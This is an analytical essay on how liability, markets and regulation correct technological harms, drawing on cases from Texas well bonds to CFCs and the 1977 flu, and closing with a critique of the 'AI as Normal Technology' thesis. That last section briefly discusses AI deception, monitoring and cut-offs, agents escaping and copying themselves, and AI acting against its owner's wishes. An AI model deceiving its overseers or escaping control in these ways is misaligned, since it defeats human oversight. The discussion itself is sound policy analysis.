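In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, a guarantee the state can collect on if the operator doesn't meet its obligations. Most firms bought their bonds from insurers. A bond's price depended on the firm's finances and environmental record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Firms that had relied on bankruptcy to escape their debts now had to pay for the risk in advance.

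Each firm had to post its bond when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when the rule would affect them. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare firms that had a bond with similar firms that didn't yet need one. The table shows the percentage of firms that left the industry each year, with years starting in March.

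| Firm size | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule drove out many small firms but hardly affected large ones, as the theory predicts, since large firms already had assets to lose. Among the smallest four-fifths of firms, those that stayed cut output by about 5 percent. Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records.

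The rule had large environmental effects. The number of wells orphaned by firms that left the industry fell from about 16 a month before the rule to about 3 a month afterwards. Boomhower also found that violations of the state's water-protection rules fell by about 25 percent across the industry, and that blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69 percent.

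The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the evidence on orphan wells. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so he compared the whole state before and after the law passed, and something else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. He still estimated a 51 percent fall when he used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, but that figure is imprecise because Louisiana's industry is small.

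Part of the improvement came from firms becoming more careful, which other firms can learn from, and part came from the worst operators leaving. The bonds did not cover the full cost of plugging wells. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that a bond can amount to about $2,500 a well, while plugging one costs $20,000 to $40,000. Insurers' scrutiny may therefore have mattered as much as the size of the bond, since an operator with a bad record could not get an affordable one.

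### Subsidiaries and unwanted wells

The US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* gave companies that put dangerous work in subsidiaries more protection from liability. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the government can make the owner or operator of a polluted site pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million for the worst sites. Before the decision, courts in some parts of the country held the parent of a bankrupt subsidiary liable as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere seldom held parents liable in such cases. The Supreme Court decided that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting plant itself.

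Parent companies with plants in the stricter regions therefore gained protection that parent companies elsewhere already had. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies. To rule out other explanations, they compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals.

In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained liability protection increased the toxic waste they put into the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to other plants. They also became 15 to 17 percent less likely to change their production processes in ways that reduce pollution. Output and employment did not change measurably, so higher production doesn't explain the extra waste. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, where a parent's liability matters most.

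These results fit Shavell's theory closely, though the effect is much smaller than in Texas. One likely reason is that a separate law still regulated waste at operating plants, whereas small Texas producers had little else to deter them. The data also have gaps. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85 percent of the reports for individual chemicals list no release to the ground. The study measures pounds of waste rather than injuries, so it can't show how many people the extra pollution harmed.

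Akey and Appel's examples of very large claims involve companies that couldn't pay. The government sought $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but all three filed for bankruptcy and the government recovered only a fraction of these amounts.

Another study found that each extra layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is only a correlation, and businesses that pollute more may have other reasons for complex corporate structures.

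A company can also pass on a liability by selling the asset that carries it, such as an oil or gas well that will need plugging. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, covers hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), about 8 percent of wells changed operators in a typical year, and the least valuable wells tended to go to the smallest firms. Five years after a sale, wells that no longer produced were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than unsold wells. The gap was widest for wells sold to small firms.

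Such sales aren't always a way to avoid cleanup costs, because a small firm with lower expenses can run an old well at a profit. But the sale moves the duty to plug the well from a firm that can pay to one that may not be able to. A rule that covers only the current owner's assets lets sellers avoid cleanup costs this way.

### Does product liability add anything?

Texas and *Bestfoods* concern harm to outsiders, and lawsuits may do less for safety when the victims are customers. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued that the costs of liability may exceed its benefits for widely sold products, because buyers avoid products they hear are dangerous and regulators set standards for many of the rest. For every dollar a victim receives, at least another dollar goes to lawyers and courts. They cited research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood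 vaccine, none of which showed that greater liability had made the product safer.

The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a few studies were too little evidence to abandon products liability law, and that Polinsky and Shavell were too confident about markets and regulators. They also argued that, besides serving as a deterrent, the law gives an injured person the right to hold the company responsible and demand compensation.

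That last argument is about justice, so accident statistics can't settle it. On deterrence, Polinsky and Shavell have a good case for products that many people buy and regulators already watch closely. However, passengers respond only weakly to air crashes, which suggests that customers put less pressure on companies than they assume. Their case also doesn't extend to products that mainly endanger people other than the buyers, or to new products whose risks neither buyers nor regulators understand yet.

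Liability affects which products companies invent as well as how carefully they make them. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that it can encourage or discourage invention. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they studied American states that limited doctors' liability for malpractice. Inventors patented fewer medical devices after these reforms, probably because doctors who feared lawsuits less had less reason to buy safer equipment.

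Their later paper, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), concerns lawsuits over defective jaw implants around 1990. The small implant maker went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them cost so much that it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents for new implants then fell by about a third compared with patents for other devices.

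Making a richer party liable therefore helps only if that party earns enough from the business to stay in it. Both papers count patents, which measure invention rather than injuries, so neither shows whether patients became safer.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. The update used 21 data fields, but the software supplied only 20 values, so computers crashed when they tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many by hand. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to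 cover only 10 to 20 percent of that.

CrowdStrike's shares fell 11 percent on the day of the outage and by early August were down more than a third, although technology shares in general were also falling. By early 2025, CrowdStrike's shares had risen above their price before the outage. Most customers had stayed, partly because replacing security software across a large organisation is slow and risky, and CrowdStrike had offered them extra products as compensation.

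The courts acted more slowly. CrowdStrike's standard contract limits its liability to roughly the fees a customer has paid. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at $500 million, sued in Georgia in October 2024. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited any liability to less than $10 million, and blamed Delta's own systems for its slow recovery. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue claims including gross negligence, which could let it collect more than the contract allows. The judge did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent.

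If such limits hold, a software company pays about the same for an outage whether it costs a customer $10 million or $500 million. Passengers stranded by Delta had no contract with CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike still had strong reasons to prevent a repeat, and began releasing such updates in stages so that a fault would show up on a few machines first. Other software companies already did this, and CrowdStrike could have done so before the outage, but the precaution was not worth enough to the company until the failure was widely publicized.

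### Losses beyond the value of a company

Consistent with Nielsen's safety loop, market pressure worked best against sudden, visible failures that cost the company itself money, such as a reactor shutdown or an explosion at a listed company's refinery. It did little about abandoned wells and buried waste. Rules that made somebody pay helped with both, but only up to the value of the bond or the company's assets.

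None of these studies includes a catastrophe, because there have been none to compare, and extending their results to one would give absurd answers. At a loss of $164 million per casualty, a chemical company worth $100 billion would lose its entire value after about 610 deaths or serious injuries, and its shareholders would lose nothing more if another million people were killed or seriously injured.

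## Case histories of warnings heeded, delayed and ignored

Shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth, so preventing the largest harms may depend on somebody acting on a warning. Seven well-documented cases show how long that can take: the Year 2000 date fault, the Boeing 737 MAX, the gas leak at Bhopal, asbestos, leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons and the influenza of 1977.

The seven cases can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened, but not how often people heed warnings or how often warnings are right, because they are famous cases and not a random sample. After a disaster, historians search the archives for an early warning and usually find one. They rarely write about a fault that an engineer corrected the next day. The cases also differ in too many ways to prove why one correction came sooner than another.

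### The Year 2000 date fault

The Y2K bug, Pinker's main example of a false alarm, prompted a very early warning. In 1971 the American programmer Robert Bemer published *What's the Date?*, an article about a new standard for writing dates. A note in it advises "extreme caution" in shortening the year to two digits for machines, but does not mention what would happen in 2000. Bemer warned again in 1979. According to Time's *The History And The Hype*, he met only derision, and the Pentagon promised to change its dates around 1974 but did nothing.

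Senior managers had little reason to heed warnings while the deadline was far away. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalls a bank where he worked in 1986. His manager pointed out that the accounting software it was installing would begin to fail in 1999. Senior staff answered that the board had approved the plan and that they would tolerate no opposition. The manager resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs.

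The New York Stock Exchange began its Y2K repairs around 1989, but most organisations waited until the second half of the 1990s. Market pressure then had a large effect. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, reports that by 1997 most audit firms had told clients to get their essential systems certified, or the auditors might not approve their accounts. Visa prepared to charge banks whose terminals rejected cards that expired in 2000. Engineers could also test for failures by turning a clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. The reactor at a Swedish nuclear plant shut down during the same kind of test in 1998.

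The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for the Y2K bug, and worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of this was wasted and that nearly everyone should have repaired systems only when they failed. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, yet the country had no serious trouble. Many organisations also began their 2000 financial year during 1999 without any critical system failing. Quiggin attributes the waste to lopsided incentives, since a manager who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure, while one who recommended repairs could claim success if nothing happened.

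The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) defends the spending on Y2K repairs, arguing that late starters benefited from tools and repairs that others had already paid for. Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's work on the problem and so had an interest in defending it, adds that the cost of repairing a line of code fell from a dollar or two to a few cents. Quiggin replies that, in that case, Australia should have waited too, but somebody had to pay for the tools first.

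Italy is also a weaker comparison than Quiggin suggests. Thomas quotes one estimate that it spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, which was half the American figure but still substantial. A lack of reported trouble does not prove that there was none. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international coordination centre, although reliable news services had described many there.

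Quiggin has the better case on small organisations. Anderson surveyed more than a hundred departments and colleges at Cambridge University and found no fault that would have had a serious effect if left until January 2000. Experts also greatly overestimated failures of chips inside machinery. In early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail, but tests late that year pointed to 0.001 percent.

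But fixing Y2K faults only after a failure works only if somebody notices the failure. From January 2000 a program used by nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received incorrect results from tests for Down's syndrome. The fault was discovered when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition. Repairs to banks, power stations and medical equipment were therefore probably worthwhile, while many small firms could have waited. People heeded the warning about Y2K but spent too much on repairs.

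### The Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial aviation has strict regulators, competing manufacturers, independent investigators and customers who fear crashes. A flaw in one Boeing design still killed 346 people.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS wrongly. Boeing kept the design, later allowed MCAS to move the tail's horizontal stabilizer farther, and left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

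Competition made this worse. Airbus was selling a more efficient rival, and airlines wanted a new 737 that their pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed such training, so it had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Airlines were pressing for lower training costs and did not know about the danger that came with them.

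On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off the flight-control software MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. The crew regained control with the help of an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The same plane flew again the next day with a different crew and crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault. It also estimated that, without a correction, the 737 MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States did so on March 13. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare readings from both sensors.

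Regulators acted within five months of the first crash, and the same fault has not caused another crash since. The case supports the weak claim, but it also shows that one of the world's safest industries can miss a fault that its own engineers have questioned.

In January 2021, after the grounding, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. It agreed the same day to defer the prosecution. In May 2024 it found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. A year later it decided to drop the case, and in return Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures, according to Fortune (2025).

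In 2023, Judge Reed O'Connor said Boeing's crime might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crash victims' families appeal US judge's decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2025). He approved the dismissal of the criminal case in November 2025 because he thought he had no authority to refuse it, but he said the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe (Insurance Journal, 2026). The families appealed and lost on March 31, 2026, when the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the law on victims' rights did not let it review the merits of the dismissal. In May the court refused to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The only person prosecuted, a former Boeing pilot, was acquitted in 2022.

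The ruling attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. This is incomplete, because better-informed pilots would still have had to counteract software that relied on one faulty sensor. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion by most estimates, so the company lost far more money through lost sales and payments to airlines than through the prosecution.

### Bhopal

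Union Carbide, an American chemical company, made pesticide at a plant in Bhopal, India. In 1982 a safety team from its headquarters inspected the plant and listed dozens of hazards, including the possibility of a large toxic release. The same year, a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, began publishing articles predicting a disaster. Managers dealt with some of the hazards, but the plant was losing money and they were cutting staff and maintenance.

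By December 1984 the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had switched off the refrigeration for its tanks of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid. The equipment for neutralising or burning escaping gas was also out of service or inadequate. On the night of December 2, water got into one tank and started a violent reaction. About 40 tonnes of gas drifted over the city, killing thousands of people and injuring hundreds of thousands.

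India sought about $3.3 billion in damages and settled in 1989 for $470 million. Union Carbide could have paid much more, but an American judge had sent the lawsuits to India, where courts awarded much less for a death or injury. Indian authorities eventually compensated about 570,000 people, so the settlement came to roughly $820 each before interest. When courts measure harm largely by lost income, they award little for injuries to poor people, so even a company that can pay has less reason to protect them.

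In 1986, two years after the Bhopal gas leak, India passed a general environmental protection act, and the US Congress required companies to tell communities about dangerous chemicals kept nearby. Compensation for the victims was still in dispute in 2023, when India's Supreme Court rejected a request for more. Workers did not remove 337 tonnes of toxic waste from the abandoned plant until January 2025.

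### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Asbestos resists fire, so builders, shipyards and car makers used it widely. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its sharp dust was damaging workers' health. In 1930 a government study of 363 British asbestos workers found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them. Britain regulated dust in asbestos factories the next year, but the rules did not protect the much larger number of people who installed the material. Asbestos use in the United States kept growing until 1973.

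Action on asbestos was delayed partly because the cancers it causes appear only 20 to 50 years after exposure, and partly because producers controlled much of the early research. In 1936 American manufacturers began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York, on condition that they could decide what to publish. In the 1940s the laboratory found tumours in mice exposed to asbestos, but the report published in 1951 left them out.

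Courts eventually forced a change in the asbestos industry. In 1973 an American appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker, because manufacturers had not warned him of dangers they should have known about. Thousands of claims followed, and Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. The trust set up to pay its victims soon ran short of money, and for decades it has paid only a small fraction of each claim's value. Britain banned the last type of asbestos still in use in 1999, and the United States did so in 2024, after a court had overturned an earlier ban. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year.

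Leaded petrol also had an early warning. American companies began selling it in 1923 because a lead compound made engines run smoothly. In October 1924, five workers who had been making the compound at a New Jersey refinery died, some after hallucinating. At a government conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

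A government committee found no good reason to ban leaded petrol but recommended further research. For about forty years, most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor paid by the lead and petrol companies. Kehoe argued that some lead in the body was natural and harmless, because he found it even in people who did not work with it. But those people had taken in lead from food, water and dishes, so their levels did not show what was natural. Clair Patterson, a geochemist whose work on the age of the Earth required samples free of lead contamination, saw the mistake and argued in 1965 that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount.

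The first effective measure against leaded petrol was only partly a response to the danger of lead. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins a converter, so filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and 1991. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's prediction.

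### Chlorofluorocarbons

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs don't react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

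Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the second step, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The market responded first. Some American customers stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and in 1975 the manufacturer S. C. Johnson stopped using them in its products. Cheap alternatives made the switch easy. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and DuPont, the largest producer, argued that the theory that they damaged the ozone layer was unproven.

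In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had marked them as probable errors. The loss was much worse than anyone had forecast, because chemists had not realised that ice clouds over Antarctica speed up ozone destruction. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required CFC production to fall by half. They later strengthened it to require a complete phase-out, and every country has now joined.

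NASA scientists later simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2065 two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone, and people in cities such as Washington could burn in about five minutes of summer sun. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The simulation and the estimate both probably overstate what the 1987 treaty achieved, because governments would surely have acted eventually as the ozone disappeared. A fairer comparison is with a treaty signed ten or twenty years later. That delay would still have caused a great deal of extra damage, because CFCs remain in the air for decades.

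The response to ozone depletion is the best case for the strong claim. People corrected a technology that could have caused a catastrophe, and most of them acted on a theory before they could see any harm. But they were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought that if manufacturers had happened to use bromine in their refrigerants instead, the ozone hole might have covered the whole world by the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to explain it.

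### The 1977 influenza

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared in northeast China, and within a year it had spread around the world. Viruses of this type had stopped circulating among people in 1957, so most of those who fell ill were under about 25 and had no immunity.

The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza mutates constantly as it spreads, so 27 years of circulation would have changed it greatly. It most likely came from a laboratory freezer. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* considers two possibilities, a laboratory accident and an escape from a live-vaccine trial. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* adds that many samples were sensitive to temperature, which is typical of viruses that scientists have weakened for such vaccines. In 2004 the virologist Peter Palese reported that a Chinese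 colleague had told him of vaccine trials in which several thousand military recruits received live virus.

No laboratory has admitted to a release, and *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* notes that the theory remains unconfirmed. The genetic evidence that somebody had stored the virus is very strong, but the evidence that the release came from a vaccine trial rather than an ordinary accident is weaker.

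In early 1976 a swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (Dowdle, 2006) describes a panel of 15 experts that put the chance of further outbreaks at 10 percent. The United States vaccinated more than 40 million people anyway. The virus never spread further, and the vaccine appears to have caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disease.

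In April 1976, participants at a World Health Organization meeting learned that researchers in several places planned to make live vaccines from the Fort Dix virus. The meeting's report urged extreme caution because such a vaccine might spread the infection. A different H1N1 strain escaped in 1977, so the warning was right about the kind of accident but not the exact virus. If work prompted by the Fort Dix scare caused the release, then preparations for a pandemic that never happened caused the 1977 pandemic.

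Nobody could withdraw the virus, and its descendants circulated for more than 25 years. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, and the evidence for the often-cited figure of 700,000 is poor. Similar mistakes have continued. In 2005 health authorities discovered that laboratories in 18 countries had received test samples containing the H2N2 virus, to which nobody born since 1968 is immune. This time the warning was heeded, and the laboratories were quickly told to destroy the samples.

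### Dates, delays and harms

The next table lists the delay in each case between the first credible warning and the first step that clearly reduced the danger. Choosing both dates requires judgement. For example, the delay for CFCs would be 4 years instead of 13 if the American ban on sprays counted as that first step.

| Case | First credible warning | First effective correction | Delay | Main harm | Channel that acted |
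|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 fault | 1971 | Widespread repairs from about 1996 | 25 years | Mostly minor faults; repairs costing $300–500 billion | Market and engineering |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2015 | Grounding, 2019 | 3 years | 346 deaths | Law (regulators), then engineering |
| Bhopal | 1982 | New laws, 1986 | 4 years | 4,000–10,000 deaths | Law |
| Asbestos | 1898 | Falling use in the US from 1973 | 75 years | Probably millions of deaths | Law (courts and regulators) |
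| Leaded petrol | 1925 | Unleaded petrol in the US, 1975 | 50 years | Damage to children's brains and adults' hearts worldwide | Law and engineering |
| CFCs | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | Antarctic ozone hole, extra skin cancers | Law (treaty), with some market pressure |
| 1977 influenza | 1976 | None before the outbreak | – | Worldwide epidemic, death toll uncertain | None |

The length of a delay matters less than the harm done during it. The Y2K warning went unheeded for decades, but the fault could do little damage until the late 1990s. The delay in acting on warnings about the 737 MAX was much shorter, but it led to hundreds of deaths.

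The asbestos row also casts doubt on the usual count of technological catastrophes, which is zero because it includes only single events. Asbestos kills 200,000 people a year, or a million every five years, so over several decades it meets the threshold for a catastrophe. Premise 1 of the argument from the safety record is then false, and so is the strong claim as applied to slow harms. A defender could reply that asbestos never threatened society's ability to correct the problem. This is true and important, but it supports only the narrower claim that no technology has yet done so much damage that people could not respond.

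### The "Late lessons" reports

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is the largest collection of cases like these. The first volume, published in 2001, draws 12 lessons from 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The second, published in 2013, adds studies of leaded petrol, mercury, tobacco smoke and other hazards. Most are what the agency calls false negatives, cases in which nobody took preventive action despite an early warning.

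Case histories chosen because harm occurred can show that warnings usually came first, but not how often warnings turn out to be right. Suppose scientists give 1,000 warnings and 50 of the hazards prove real. A historian who studies only those 50 will find an early warning every time, although 95 percent of the warnings were wrong.

The agency acknowledged this gap in its first volume and tried to fill it in the second. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation of harmless things. They accepted only four as false alarms: swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In most of the others, they concluded that the risk was real, scientists were still unsure, or no regulation had followed the alarm.

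A commentary from Cambridge Network objects to the definition of a false alarm, which requires that somebody took preventive action. A warning that frightened millions of people but led to no rule would not qualify. The definition suits the review's purpose of judging whether regulators overreact, but it leaves out most of the warnings that officials rightly ignored.

Four out of 88 is also not the rate of false alarms, because the list came from critics' complaints rather than a sample of warnings, and because a case can stay in the uncertain group for decades. To find the rate, researchers would have to list every serious warning from a particular year, such as 1980, and follow each one. The review does show that critics often call a risk imaginary before anyone has shown that it is.

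### What separates quick correction from slow

People correct a fault sooner when the harm comes soon after its cause. A crash shows within minutes that something is wrong with an aircraft, whereas an asbestos worker may fall ill thirty years after breathing the dust. Even if everyone had stopped using asbestos when the first cancers appeared, workers exposed over the previous three decades would still have been at risk. Deaths in Britain from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, kept rising for more than ten years after the 1999 ban.

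Being able to trace harm to its source can partly make up for a long delay. Mesothelioma has few causes other than asbestos, so a sick worker can usually prove what caused it, and lawsuits bankrupted dozens of companies. Lead from petrol lowered the IQ of millions of children by a few points each, but no parent could prove that it had harmed a particular child, and the makers of leaded petrol never faced lawsuits on the same scale. The 1977 flu virus carried clear genetic evidence that it had been stored in a freezer, but nothing identified which one, so there was nobody to sue or inspect.

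Correction also depends on who is hurt and whether they have power over the producer. The owners of faulty computers would have suffered from Y2K themselves, and they paid for the repairs. Airlines could refuse to fly the 737 MAX. The people living around the Bhopal plant were neither customers nor shareholders, and most were too poor to move. CFCs threatened everyone, including voters in the countries that produced them. Before the treaty, an American government analysis found that the health benefits to Americans alone would far exceed the cost, so the United States had a selfish reason to act even though most of the benefits would go to others.

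The longest delays occurred where producers controlled the evidence. Asbestos companies could withhold Saranac's results, and the lead industry paid for most of the research on its own product. Boeing knew far more about MCAS than the FAA did until the flight recorders gave investigators their own data. University chemists gave the warning about CFCs, and a publicly funded survey with no stake in the product found the damage. Anyone with a computer could test it for the Y2K fault by changing the date.

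CFCs don't fit the rest of this pattern, because the harm was delayed and nobody could trace a skin cancer to a particular refrigerator. Independent evidence probably helped, but so did the structure of the industry. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they expected to sell the replacements. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Seven cases are too few to tell how much each condition matters, since even four conditions that are either present or absent can combine in 16 ways.

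## Arguments about whether AI differs from earlier technologies

The argument from the safety record applies to AI only if people are developing AI in the same way as earlier technologies (premise 4). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest defence of that premise in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

### AI as a normal technology

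Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough, and that its effects will spread over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. They argue that methods may improve suddenly, but most benefits and risks arise when people use the products, and adoption is slow.

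"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. It cites a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as scoring criminal suspects or screening families for child abuse. Most of them relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to rearrange their factories around it.

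Narayanan and Kapoor give four reasons to expect AI to stay under control:

1. A system has to do well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly stole them from the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.
2. Poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Companies will therefore pay for monitoring, for automatic cut-offs, and for limits on what a system can reach.
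3. Regulation can fill the gaps that markets leave. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when the law made them bear the cost.
4. Deception by an AI is "a mere engineering problem". Developers can examine the inside of a system, use other AI to catch it lying, and put further defences around it.

The first reason is a good answer to stories about a machine that takes one careless order literally and destroys the world. But one of their own examples shows that a system can pass its early tests for the wrong reason. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do only after suspecting an infection.

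The second reason applies to errors that hurt the customer, so it gives companies an incentive to reduce the user's expected loss (*u* in the earlier notation) but not everyone else's (*e*). The third eventually held for steamboats, but the effective law came fourteen years after the one that failed, and about 1,560 people died in between.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge exceptions. AI might bring such large competitive benefits that companies or governments race to deploy it with too little oversight. A single company's agent, meaning an AI program that carries out tasks on its own, might control almost every consumer device, and its failure could do enormous damage before the company went out of business. An agent might also escape and copy itself. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They also concede that neither markets nor regulators have dealt well with social media, where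 it is hard to prove that a product caused harm. They expect some uses of AI to resemble social media more than cars or aircraft.

These exceptions include most of the ways AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. The essay also describes a predicted median outcome. That prediction could be right even if the essay is wrong about the worst few percent of outcomes, which is where a catastrophe would be. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues in response that gradual effects don't prove that AI belongs with past technologies. This is correct, because a dangerous technology can also spread slowly, as asbestos did.

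### Their revisions in 2026

In May 2026 the two replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not of safety. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, states that slow adoption offers no protection against deliberate misuse. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it uses a new system, but a criminal doesn't. To counter misuse, they propose resilience, which means strengthening whatever an attacker would target. For instance, governments could pay for security testing at hospitals and power companies, and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen their orders better. The two prefer this to restricting AI models because they expect rivals to match any restricted model within months.

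The point about criminals also applies to an AI system that acts against its owner's wishes, because such a system doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it either.

In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He doubts that such a breakthrough in a laboratory would quickly transform the world, because many bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory. A new medicine, for example, still needs clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years. This argument is strong for benefits but weaker for harms, because people can cause damage without first running a trial.

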